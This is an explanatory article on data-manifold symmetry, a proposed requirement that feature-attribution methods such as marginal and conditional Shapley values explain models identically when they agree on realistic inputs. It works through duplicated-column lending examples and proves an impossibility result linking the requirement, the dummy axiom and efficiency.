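# Data-manifold symmetry: should an explanation depend only on how a model behaves on observed data?

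## Explanations, the data manifold and the requirement stated

Data-manifold symmetry is a proposed requirement on methods that explain the predictions of machine-learning models. If two models give the same output on every input that can realistically occur, a method must explain both in the same way on those inputs, even if the models differ elsewhere. The requirement matters because a model usually accepts far more inputs than occur in practice. For example, a lender's scoring model will return a score for a three-year-old with a mortgage, although no training example constrained that score. Several popular explanation methods query models on such inputs, and the outputs affect how the methods explain a real applicant's score. Researchers disagree about whether using these outputs is a fault in the methods or an unavoidable part of finding out how a model works.

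### Feature attributions

The model $f$ takes a list of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, such as a person's age and income, and returns a number $f(x)$, the prediction. A *feature attribution* explains that prediction by giving each feature a number for its contribution. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) defines an attribution method as any mapping that takes an input and a model and returns $d$ numbers, one per feature. Here, $E$ denotes the method and $E(f, x)$ its output.

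For a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$, the obvious attribution to feature $i$ is $\beta_i x_i$. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that this compares the feature's actual value with zero, and what zero means can depend on an arbitrary coding choice. In their example, a model uses height, weight and gender, and a man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if male is coded as 0, but −10 from an equivalent model if male is coded as 1. An attribution therefore compares the actual input with other inputs, and most of the dispute over data-manifold symmetry is about which other inputs to use.

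LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), runs the model on many variants of the input, each made by switching off parts at random. The parts are words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image, and LIME switches a patch off by greying it out. It then fits a linear model with only a few non-zero coefficients to the model's outputs, giving more weight to variants close to the original, and those coefficients are the explanation. One classifier in the paper sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME traced one of its predictions to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject.

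Gradient methods use calculus. They take the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which measures how fast the prediction changes when that feature alone moves slightly. This can miss a feature that plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, although the output differs from its value at $x = 0$. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, picks a baseline input $x'$ (for images, often an all-black picture), travels in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$, and accumulates the derivatives along the way:

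$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

### Shapley values need a value function

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Chen and colleagues explain them with a company. Let $v(S)$ be the profit on a day when only the employees in the set $S$ come to work. An employee's Shapley value is the amount by which profit rises when that person arrives, averaged over every order in which the staff could arrive. To explain a prediction, treat the features as the employees. With two features there are only two orders, so

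$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big],$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{2\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})\big].$$

The two attributions add up to $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\varnothing)$. Usually, $v(\{1,2\})$ is the prediction itself and $v(\varnothing)$ is the average prediction, so the attributions sum to the difference between them, a property called *efficiency*.

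That leaves $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$. Unlike a company, which can open with one employee missing, $f$ cannot run on $x_1$ alone, so someone must choose a rule for the model's output when only some features are known. This rule is the *value function*, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

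The common approach is to fill in the missing features with plausible values and average the model's outputs. What counts as plausible depends on whether the known features have a say:

- *Marginal filling-in* ignores the known features and draws the missing ones from the whole population: $v(\{1\}) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_1, X_2)]$.
- *Conditional filling-in* draws the missing features only from cases that match the known ones: $v(\{1\}) = \mathbb{E}[f(X_1, X_2) \mid X_1 = x_1]$.

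The resulting attributions are the marginal Shapley value (called "interventional" in many papers) and the conditional Shapley value (called "observational" in some). A simpler variant replaces each missing feature with a fixed baseline value. According to Sarpong and Commey, the marginal and conditional value functions agree only when the features are independent.

Some of the confusion in the literature comes from the paper that made Shapley attributions popular, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). It defined SHAP with a conditional value function, then approximated that function by assuming independent features to make computation easier. This assumption turns conditional filling-in into marginal filling-in, so users of the standard software have often computed a marginal quantity even though SHAP was defined conditionally. As *ExplainerPFN*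 (2026) summarizes, later writers call marginal methods "true to the model", because these methods query the model on any input, however implausible, and say that conditional methods try to be "true to the data".

### The data manifold and inputs outside it

The *data manifold* is the set of inputs that can realistically occur. *Why you should care about on-manifold explanations*, a page by the London AI company Faculty, uses drivers' age and driving experience as an example. When a population of drivers is plotted by these two features, the points cluster around a line, because people gain driving experience as they age. The model accepts any point in the plane, including *off-manifold inputs*, which never occur in the data, such as a 20-year-old with 40 years' experience.

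Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), at the same company, made the idea more exact in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. They suppose that a small number $d$ of hidden factors generate all $n$ observed features, apart from a little noise. Real data can then vary in only $d$ directions, and the features must satisfy $n - d$ equations, or constraints. The drivers example has two features, one hidden factor and one constraint. If everybody learned to drive at 18, the constraint would be "experience equals age minus 18".

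Strictly, a manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional counterpart, but real data do not always fit that definition. *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a data manifold may cross itself, so that the number of directions in which data can vary differs from place to place, and therefore assumes a finite union of manifolds. Much of the work on explanations uses the word more loosely, for whatever region the data occupy. In tabular data, logic often sets the boundary of that region. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) gives the example of a table with one column for whether a person has children and another for whether the first child is a boy. No row can combine "no children" with "first child a boy".

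Explanation methods arrive at such rows by mixing records. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that half the drivers in a dataset are 20 with 2 years' experience, that the other half are 60 with 40 years' experience, and that $f$ sets an insurance premium. To explain the premium of a 20-year-old, a Shapley calculation needs $v(\{\text{age}\})$. Marginal filling-in holds age at 20 and draws experience from everybody:

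$$v(\{\text{age}\}) = \tfrac12 f(20, 2) + \tfrac12 f(20, 40).$$

Half of this term is the premium of a driver who cannot exist. Conditional filling-in draws the experience value only from the 20-year-olds and gives $f(20, 2)$. It uses only real drivers, but it requires knowing how the features depend on each other, which is hard to estimate in a table with dozens of columns.

Mase and colleagues list what mixing produces in ordinary datasets: people who graduated from high school before they were born, people who live in both Idaho and Los Angeles County, and patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic. In an earlier paper, *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019), the same three authors used a working definition of "realistic" and found that sampling each feature independently produces many more unrealistic points than a held-out dataset contains.

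The effect is easy to see in images. Frye and colleagues show a handwritten digit with some of its pixels kept and the rest taken from other digits, which produces speckled jumbles that no one would write. LIME greys out patches of a photograph, and the result also looks unlike ordinary photographs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes how this can go wrong. If a classifier happens to output "dog" whenever a picture has many random black pixels, the explanation of a real dog photograph may depend heavily on that quirk. Sundararajan and colleagues had speculated in 2017 that Shapley-style mixtures of input and baseline could cause the same problem.

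Plain gradients also depend on how a model behaves off the data, even though they stay close to the real input. Each partial derivative measures how the output changes when one feature moves and the others stay fixed, and for the drivers that step leaves the line. Two models can therefore agree everywhere on the line and still have different slopes in directions off it.

### The requirement

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the support of the data distribution, which is roughly the region where data can fall. An explanation method $E$ meets the requirement if, for any two models $f$ and $g$,

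$$f(x) = g(x) \ \text{ for every } x \in \mathcal{X} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad E(f, x) = E(g, x) \ \text{ for every } x \in \mathcal{X}.$$

If two insurers quote the same premium to every driver who could exist, the condition requires both insurers' quotes for any such driver to get the same explanation, even if they would quote very different premiums for the 20-year-old with 40 years' experience. It doesn't specify how a method should explain the premium for that impossible driver.

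The idea appears under several names. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, come closest to the statement above with what they call "strong implementation invariance", which they describe as "perhaps reasonable". Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, adopt much the same principle for scoring explanations. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, have a version that allows for small differences between models. If two models differ by at most $\delta$ on a chosen region, their value functions may differ by at most a fixed multiple of $\delta$. Setting $\delta$ to zero recovers the requirement for that region.

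Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, go further and ban synthetic inputs in their definition of feature attribution. LIME and the usual sampling version of SHAP do not meet that definition. Li and Ting grant that those methods serve a different aim, understanding the model across its whole input space, but think that aim has limited practical use. Their ban restricts how a method builds an explanation, whereas data-manifold symmetry restricts only the result. A method that uses only a model's outputs on real inputs also satisfies the symmetry, because it cannot distinguish $f$ from $g$.

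Meeting the requirement is also no evidence that an explanation is informative, because a method that assigns zero to every feature of every model meets it. A violation, however, shows that the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs has affected the explanation of a realistic one.

A symmetry is a change to one thing that leaves another unchanged. Here, the change replaces the model $f$ with $f + h$, where $h$ is any function that equals zero throughout $\mathcal{X}$. These changes form a group, because adding two such functions gives a third and subtracting one undoes it. The requirement is that the explanation stays the same, so $E(f + h, x) = E(f, x)$ for every $x$ in $\mathcal{X}$. Frye and colleagues show how to construct such changes. Each of their constraints equals zero on real data, so adding one to any input of the model changes the formula but not its predictions on realistic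 data. For example, "years of driving" can be rewritten as "age minus 18".

Other researchers also want to define interpretability in terms of symmetries. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, argue that existing definitions give no way to test whether a model is interpretable, and that symmetries would. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) replies that their framework leaves unclear how a broken symmetry leads to a concrete failure of an existing method. The same objection applies to the data-manifold requirement. Stating it does not show that anyone is worse off when a method violates it, which needs separate evidence.

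### Similar names, different properties

Shapley values have a separate "symmetry" axiom, which compares two features within one model rather than two models. If swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ never changes the output, as in $f = x_1 + x_2$, and the two features have equal values in the input being explained, they must get equal credit.

Implementation invariance, which compares two models, is the property closest to data-manifold symmetry. Sundararajan and colleagues require equal attributions for two networks whose outputs are equal on *all* inputs, even if the networks compute those outputs differently. They show that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass credit backwards through a network layer by layer, can fail this requirement. Data-manifold symmetry is stricter, because models that agree on all inputs also agree on the data, so a method that satisfies it explains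 them identically there. But a method can satisfy implementation invariance and still explain two models differently when they differ only on impossible inputs. Lin and colleagues call implementation invariance "weak" and data-manifold symmetry "strong".

Other properties concern how an explanation should respond when the input is transformed and the model stays fixed. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, study networks whose predictions do not change under transformations such as reordering the nodes of a graph, and they require explanations to respect this invariance. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) gives the example of an image shifted sideways, where the highlighted region should shift with it. A method could pass every test of this kind and fail data-manifold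 symmetry, or the reverse.

### What counts as "observed data"

The formal statement uses the support of the distribution, but authors also have in mind the finite dataset or a region of high density. A smaller region makes the requirement stricter, because more pairs of models agree on it and a method must give both models in each pair the same explanation.

The requirement is very demanding if "observed data" means only the finite dataset, because two models can match on all 5,000 rows of a table and still disagree about a realistic new customer. Yeh and colleagues describe a related problem with methods that compute conditional averages from the rows alone. If nobody else in the table shares any of a person's exact feature values, such as age or income, then fixing any one feature leaves only that person's row. $v(S)$ therefore equals $f(x)$ for every non-empty $S$, and all features get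 the same attribution whatever the model does.

The support has the opposite problem. A bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution has positive density at every point, so its support is generally the entire input space. The three-year-old with a mortgage would count as data, though very rare. For such distributions, the requirement is equivalent to implementation invariance.

A high-density region avoids both difficulties but needs a threshold. Taufiq and colleagues define one version as all points where the density exceeds some $\epsilon$, and another as the smallest such region that holds at least a given share of the probability, which they set at 99.9% in one experiment. Under this reading, even exact conditional filling-in can break the requirement, because its averages include some low-density points. The data also don't determine where to put the threshold. Mase and colleagues observe that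 algorithms can flag a point as out of distribution, but there is no reliable way to say exactly where a distribution's support ends.

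## The argument and the objections, on a two-feature example

A table with a duplicated column shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a lender's records hold the same quantity twice, as $x_1$ and $x_2$, because two departments enter it. The columns match in every row, and both have mean 0. The data manifold is the line $x_1 = x_2$, and every other point in the plane is an off-manifold input. We want to explain the score of an applicant with the values (2, 2).

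Consider three models for the score:

$$f = x_1, \qquad g = x_2, \qquad k = 11x_1 - 10x_2 .$$

All three output 2 for this applicant and $x$ for any applicant with $x_1 = x_2 = x$. Data-manifold symmetry therefore requires the same explanation for all three. Off this line, their outputs can differ widely. At (2, −2), for example, $f$ returns 2, $g$ returns −2 and $k$ returns 42.

### Working out the attributions

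Each model has the form $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ with $\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 1$. The average prediction is 0, so $v(\varnothing) = 0$, and the prediction being explained is 2, so $v(\{1,2\}) = 2$. Only $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ depend on how a method fills in the missing column.

Marginal filling-in draws the missing column from the whole population, where its mean is 0. Hence $v(\{1\}) = 2\beta_1$ and $v(\{2\}) = 2\beta_2$, and the two-feature Shapley formula gives

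$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[2\beta_1 - 0\big] + \tfrac12\big[2 - 2\beta_2\big] = 2\beta_1, \qquad \phi_2 = 2\beta_2 .$$

This is an instance of a rule for all linear models, $\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$ with $\mu_i$ the feature's mean, which appears in work by Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*

Conditional filling-in looks only at applicants who share the known value. Everyone with $x_1 = 2$ also has $x_2 = 2$, so $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 2$ whichever model is in use, and

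$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[2 - 0\big] + \tfrac12\big[2 - 2\big] = 1 .$$

| Model | Output at (2, 2) | Marginal Shapley values | Conditional Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f = x_1$ | 2 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| $g = x_2$ | 2 | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| $k = 11x_1 - 10x_2$ | 2 | (22, −20) | (1, 1) |

To see where the 22 comes from, suppose the columns take only the values −2 and 2, equally often. For $k$, the marginal term is then $v(\{1\}) = \tfrac12 k(2, 2) + \tfrac12 k(2, -2) = 1 + 21$. So 21 of the 22 points come from evaluating $k$ at $(2, -2)$, which describes an applicant who cannot exist.

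Every model of the form $x_1 + c(x_1 - x_2)$ agrees with $f$ on the data, because the added term is zero wherever the columns match. The marginal attributions of such a model are $(2 + 2c, -2c)$, so a suitable $c$ produces any pair of numbers that sums to 2.

### Why off-manifold outputs should not count

Any loss computed on the data is the same for all three models, so something other than that loss must determine the choice between them. If a developer fits the coefficients by gradient descent on squared error, both coefficients receive identical updates at every step, so $\beta_1 - \beta_2$ keeps its random starting value. The trained model's marginal attributions are then $1 + (\beta_1 - \beta_2)$ for $x_1$ and $1 - (\beta_1 - \beta_2)$ for $x_2$. A penalty on squared coefficients would select $\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$, but a penalty on their absolute values would leave $f$ and $g$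 tied.

Frye and colleagues call this a garbage-in-garbage-out problem and consider it the clearest reason to avoid marginal values. Training did not shape a neural network's behaviour off the manifold, so the network may return almost anything there. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows how easily ordinary modelling can produce off-manifold inputs. If a developer adds an engineered column $x_3 = x_1 x_2$ to help the model, marginal filling-in holds $x_1$ and $x_2$ fixed and draws $x_3$ from other rows, so $x_3$ almost never equals $x_1 x_2$.

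Still, the accidental origin of a coefficient doesn't make it unreal. Nobody meant $k$ to have a coefficient of −10, but it has one.

Second, no test on data can check the off-manifold outputs. Cross-validation, held-out accuracy and years of monitoring would give the same results for $f$, $g$ and $k$. Someone who has only a file of inputs and predictions cannot tell the three apart. *ExplainerPFN*, which estimates attributions in that situation, has to be true to the data because it has no access to the model. Someone who does have access can run $k$ on (2, −2) and confirm that the output is 42, but nobody can confirm whether 42 is a good score, because no such applicant will ever repay or default.

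The off-manifold outputs also don't affect any decision about a realistic case, so three lenders using the three models would grant the same loans. But according to the marginal explanation of $k$, the second column lowered this applicant's score by 20 points, even though a higher $x_2$ always goes with a higher score in the lender's records. Li and Ting ban synthetic inputs for this reason.

The two kinds of explanation can also differ widely on real tabular data. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that ignoring dependence between features can give very wrong explanations, even of a linear model. They explained predictions from a mortgage-default model whose 28 features all summarize customers' account balances and transactions. For one customer, their conditional estimate ranked one group of features as raising the predicted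 risk most, while the standard SHAP approximation ranked the same group as lowering it most. The example doesn't show which method is correct, because the right answer for that customer is unknown.

Finally, off-manifold outputs are easy to alter. Let $x_1$ be an applicant's sex, coded as a number, and let $x_2$ be a proxy that matches it exactly. If a lender switches from $f$ to $g$, the marginal credit for sex falls from 2 to 0 while every applicant's score stays the same. Frye and colleagues point out that their constraints allow the same substitution whenever other features determine the sensitive one. They also retrained a census income model to stop responding to sex directly. The marginal credit for sex went to zero, although the model's predictions stayed the same for 98.5% of people. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate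 Models in a Rashomon Set*, describe attacks that exploit the dependence on off-manifold outputs that the requirement forbids.

The switch from $f$ to $g$ is not obviously a deception, since $g$ doesn't take sex as an input and an attribution of zero fairly describes its formula. That defence doesn't work for models that Slack and colleagues built and Kumar and colleagues discuss. These models discriminate on a protected feature for realistic applicants but not for the mixed records that SHAP generates, so the explanation doesn't show that they use the feature on real people.

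### Credit for a feature the model never reads

The table above also illustrates the best-known objection. Conditional filling-in gives $x_2$ half the credit for the output of $f$, even though changing $x_2$ alone never changes the score. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) rules this out with the dummy axiom, which requires zero attribution for any feature the formula never uses.

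They worry about what happens in practice when a company bans a feature from a model to make it fair. Even if the developers comply, a conditional attribution may still give the feature substantial credit, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model responds to it. In a small test on 442 diabetes patients, Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model that used only three of ten features, and conditional values also gave credit to the other seven. Even Aas and colleagues, who developed the conditional method, write in an appendix that non-zero credit for a feature with no influence "would be very odd".

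Shapley values still satisfy the original dummy axiom here, because that axiom is about the value function $v$, not the model $f$, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. With conditional filling-in, learning $x_2$ raises the expected score from 0 to 2, so $x_2$ is an active player in the game that $v$ defines, even though it has no effect on $f$.

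Frye and colleagues answer that an explanation should not depend on the formula. On real applicants, "the score is $x_1$" and "the score is $x_2$" are equally accurate, and conditional values measure how the model depends on the information in a feature. Kumar and colleagues note that this view helps with redlining, where a lender's model picks up a forbidden attribute through a proxy. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict mortality without using body mass index. Conditional values still gave body mass index credit, because it correlates with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. If the omitted feature were sensitive, this could expose a hidden bias.

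But this answer conflates the information a feature carries with the model's use of that feature. Implementation invariance already ensures that notation makes no difference, but $f$ and $g$ differ in more than notation, since they return different numbers at (2, −2). An auditor who needs to know whether the lender fed sex into the model, or only a proxy for it, can't tell from (1, 1), because both lenders get that result.

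The even split also depends on which columns the analyst lists. The credit for $x_1$ is 2 when it has no copies in the table, 1 with one copy, and 2/3 with two. Kumar and colleagues prove that a copy can also change the credit of a different feature. For example, suppose a model multiplies two independent features $A$ and $B$, each with mean 0. At (2, 2) the output is 4, and each feature gets 2. If the analyst adds a column $C$ that duplicates $B$, the conditional credit for $A$ rises to 8/3, while $B$ and $C$ get 2/3 each, although no prediction has changed. The marginal values for $A$ and $B$ would stay at 2 each as long as the model doesn't use $C$.

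That problem comes from conditional Shapley values, not from the requirement, which would also permit (2, 0) for all three lending models. But if attributions must sum to 2, the requirement rules out assigning zero both to $x_2$ under $f$ and to $x_1$ under $g$.

### The causal argument for querying the function itself

Janzing and colleagues think the conditional definition of SHAP was a mistake, and that the marginal approximation in the software was the right quantity. Their argument starts from the distinction between observing a feature's value and setting it. $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1 = x_1]$ is the average of $Y$ among cases where $X_1$ happens to equal $x_1$. $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_1 = x_1)]$, in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the average of $Y$ if someone sets $X_1$ to $x_1$. The two differ when a common cause links $X_1$ to other things that affect $Y$.

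Working out the effect of doing something usually takes knowledge of what causes what in the world. Janzing and colleagues avoid this by separating a person's real attributes from the numbers that go into the program. Real income may depend on education in complicated ways, but anyone with access to the program can overwrite the income entry and leave the education entry alone. The only causal fact they need is that a program's inputs cause its output, which is true of every program. If someone sets the entries in $S$ and the remaining entries $\bar S$ keep their usual joint distribution, then

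$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

and the right-hand side is the marginal value function.

In the lending example, setting $x_2$ to 2 under $f$ leaves the average score at 0, so $x_2$ has no effect. Observing $x_2 = 2$ raises the expected score to 2, but only because such applicants also have $x_1 = 2$. Conditional filling-in counts that association as a contribution. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) builds on the argument and calls the conditional approach "fundamentally flawed" for correlated features. Software has also moved toward marginal values. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree-based models, use them by default.

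The equation is correct, so a defender of the requirement has to dispute its relevance. Setting one entry and leaving the other alone creates applicants such as (2, −2), whom the lender never scores. The −20 for $k$ is a real causal effect, but only in runs of the program that will not happen. This position is reasonable, but anyone who accepts the requirement must either give up the question "Which column produced this score?" or answer it with something other than an attribution. The question has one definite answer for $f$ and another for $g$, and only off-manifold queries can reveal them.

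Experiments have not resolved this, because each side measured error against its own definition. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models and took $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ as the true contribution. Marginal values equal this exactly, so conditional values could not have had a lower error. Aas and colleagues took exact conditional values as the truth. In one simulation with ten skewed features, their best method had an average error of 0.199, against 1.182 for the standard SHAP approximation. For $f$, (1, 1) is wrong by one point per feature under the first definition, and (2, 0) is wrong by the same amount under the second. Sarpong and Commey think the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. It becomes better posed once the user's purpose is fixed, and several purposes involve inputs off the line.

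### When inputs leave the data

Suppose the two departments start rounding differently, and an applicant arrives with the values (2, 1.9). $f$ returns 2 and $g$ returns 1.9, but $k$ returns 3. Unlike the conditional attributions, the marginal ones, (22, −20), had indicated this fragility. One can correctly respond that the new records belong to a new data manifold, on which the models no longer agree, so the requirement no longer forces their explanations to match. But this doesn't help anyone who had to choose a model before the change. Marginal attributions can also miss this kind of fragility. A nonlinear model might behave badly only at points just off the original manifold, like (2, 1.9), which random mixing rarely produces, so its marginal attributions could look ordinary.

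People also change single features. If the applicant raises $x_1$ to 3 and leaves $x_2$ at 2, her score rises to 3 under $f$, stays at 2 under $g$ and rises to 13 under $k$. She can't tell from the conditional explanation which of these will happen. In a lending case study, Chen and colleagues found that marginal values were the better guide to such changes. For rejected applicants, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a variant that compares them with a baseline with the same values for whatever they cannot change, such as age, so that all the credit goes to things they can change.

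Whether $x_2$ really stays put depends on why the columns match. If the second department simply copies its figure from the first, raising $x_1$ raises both, and all three models return 3. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) makes the general point that marginal values leave out such indirect effects. Where one feature causes the other, *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (2024) sets out formulas that add features only in causal order and fill in conditionally. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, they become

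$$\phi_1 = v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing) = 2, \qquad \phi_2 = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) = 0 .$$

All three models get (2, 0), or (0, 2) if the causation runs the other way. This meets the requirement and shows the applicant which column to work on, but it requires knowing the causal direction, which the table doesn't show. It also doesn't help when the departments measure the same thing independently. The entries then match because of a common cause, and in that case *Causal Shapley Values* finds that causal attributions equal the marginal ones. Changing one entry creates the input (3, 2), and the applicant cannot learn what will happen from an explanation that meets the requirement.

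An engineer has a similar need if the second department's feed breaks and every $x_2$ arrives as 0. The score at (2, 2) then stays at 2 under $f$, falls to 0 under $g$ and rises to 22 under $k$. These changes of 0, −2 and +20 are the marginal attributions of $x_2$ with the sign reversed. A defender of the requirement can reply that the engineer should just run the model on (2, 0), which is better than any attribution when there are only two columns. With a hundred columns, there are too many combinations to try, and a marginal value is close to a summary of such trials.

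### The data manifold is never known exactly

In the example so far, the columns always match. In practice, an analyst must estimate from a finite table how features depend on each other. Aas and colleagues acknowledge that the conditional distribution is seldom known, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still starts from the same difficulty. An exact calculation needs a distribution for every subset of known features, and $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting two rows as a match when their values were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other. The two settings gave different attributions, and nothing in the data indicated which to use.

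The lending example shows what an estimation error does. Suppose the columns match perfectly, but the analyst's estimate treats them as bell-shaped variables with equal spread and correlation $\rho$. The estimated average of $x_2$ among applicants with $x_1 = 2$ is then $2\rho$, and the conditional attribution becomes

$$\phi_1 = 2\beta_1 + \rho(\beta_2 - \beta_1).$$

At $\rho = 1$ this equals 1 for every model, and at $\rho = 0$ it is the marginal value. If $\rho$ is estimated as 0.9, $f$ gets (1.1, 0.9), which is close to the exact answer, but $k$ gets (3.1, −1.1). This difference between $f$ and $k$ breaks the requirement the method was meant to satisfy. The error is largest for the model with the most extreme off-manifold behaviour.

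Defenders can fairly say that the problem is with the estimate rather than the principle, and that a better estimate brings the explanations closer together. With an estimated correlation of 0.99, $k$ gets (1.21, 0.79). But an analyst who sees (3.1, −1.1) cannot tell whether the estimate is poor or the columns really do differ sometimes. If the true correlation were 0.9, $f$ and $k$ would disagree about many real applicants, and different explanations would be appropriate. Marginal values avoid this ambiguity because they don't require an estimate of how the features depend on each other.

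## What can be proved about which methods meet the requirement

A better estimate of the data distribution would remove the errors just described but would not end the dispute, because no attribution method can satisfy data-manifold symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency together, even when the distribution is known exactly. The example of the lender with the duplicated column proves this.

### Three demands that cannot all hold

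As before, $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ agree on every real applicant's score, the average score is 0, and the applicant being explained has values (2, 2). Suppose a method gives $f$ the attributions $(a, b)$.

1. By the requirement, $g$ must also get $(a, b)$, because the two models agree on all the data.
2. By the dummy axiom, $b = 0$, because $f$ never uses $x_2$. The same axiom applied to $g$ gives $a = 0$.
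3. By efficiency, $a + b = 2$.

The second and third steps contradict each other. The proof doesn't rely on Shapley values, so it applies to any method that returns one number per feature.

The same contradiction arises without exact copies whenever two models agree on the data but have no feature in common, as long as some prediction differs from the average. An engineered column $x_3 = x_1 x_2$ is enough, since one model can return $x_3$ and the other can multiply $x_1$ by $x_2$. If the two models share a feature, the three demands may be compatible for that pair, but the result can be absurd. For example, if the models are $x_1 + x_4$ and $x_2 + x_4$, where $x_4$ has mean 0 and is unrelated to the duplicated columns $x_1$ and $x_2$, all the credit must go to $x_4$, even for an applicant whose $x_4$ is exactly average.

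Any two of the three demands are compatible. Marginal Shapley values satisfy dummy and efficiency, and conditional Shapley values satisfy the requirement and efficiency. Satisfying the requirement and dummy is less useful, because both attributions must then be zero for every model in the lender's example. Any model $m(x_1, x_2)$ agrees on the lender's data with $m(x_1, x_1)$, which never uses the second column, and with $m(x_2, x_2)$, which never uses the first.

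Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that dummy and efficiency fix the attributions of any model that uses a single feature. They measure efficiency from a fixed baseline input instead of the average prediction, which makes no difference here if the baseline is (0, 0). So $f$ must get (2, 0) and $g$ must get (0, 2). If the method is also linear, meaning that a weighted sum of models gets the same weighted sum of attributions, then $k = 11f - 10g$ must get (22, −20). Every method that satisfies these three axioms therefore gives these extreme numbers, not just Shapley values. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that dummy and efficiency are too restrictive and keep only linearity in their own framework.

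### Judging the dummy axiom on the data alone

Trying to rescue the dummy axiom by applying it only to realistic inputs makes it more demanding. The restricted axiom gives a feature zero if some function of the other features produces the same outputs on the data. This covers every feature the formula never uses, as the original axiom does, but also features the formula uses that other features can replace on the data.

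For $f = x_1$, the lender can drop $x_2$ because the model doesn't use it. The lender could instead drop $x_1$, because $x_2$ gives the same score for every real applicant, but it can't drop both. Both attributions must therefore be zero, yet efficiency requires them to sum to 2. This contradiction arises from $f$ alone, without using $g$. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also found that simple attempts to make the axiom local lead to contradictions.

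The dummy axiom is compatible with efficiency and the requirement in its original game-theoretic form, which concerns the value function instead of the model. Conditional Shapley values satisfy all three. But this form of the axiom allows $x_2$ to receive credit under $f$, the case that made people want a dummy axiom for models.

### Why conditional values pass and marginal values fail

Suppose the columns take only the values −2, 0 and 2, each for a third of applicants, and let $p(y)$ be the share of applicants with record $y$. The conditional value function is

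$$v_f(S) = \frac{\sum_{y:\, y_S = x_S} p(y)\, f(y)}{\sum_{y:\, y_S = x_S} p(y)},$$

where $S$ is the set of known features and the sums run over records that match the applicant on them. Each output $f(y)$ has weight $p(y)$, which is zero for records that never occur. Replacing $f$ with another model that agrees with it on the data therefore changes no term, so $v_f(S)$ stays the same for every $S$, and so do the Shapley values. For continuous features, integrals replace the sums and the result holds for all inputs outside a set of probability zero. It also holds for any other method that uses only $v_f$, such as leave-one-out, which compares the full prediction with the prediction when one feature is missing.

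The marginal value function also takes its weights from real records, but it evaluates the model on mixtures of the applicant's record with others, some of which never occur:

$$v_f(S) = \sum_y p(y)\, f(x_S, y_{\bar S}).$$

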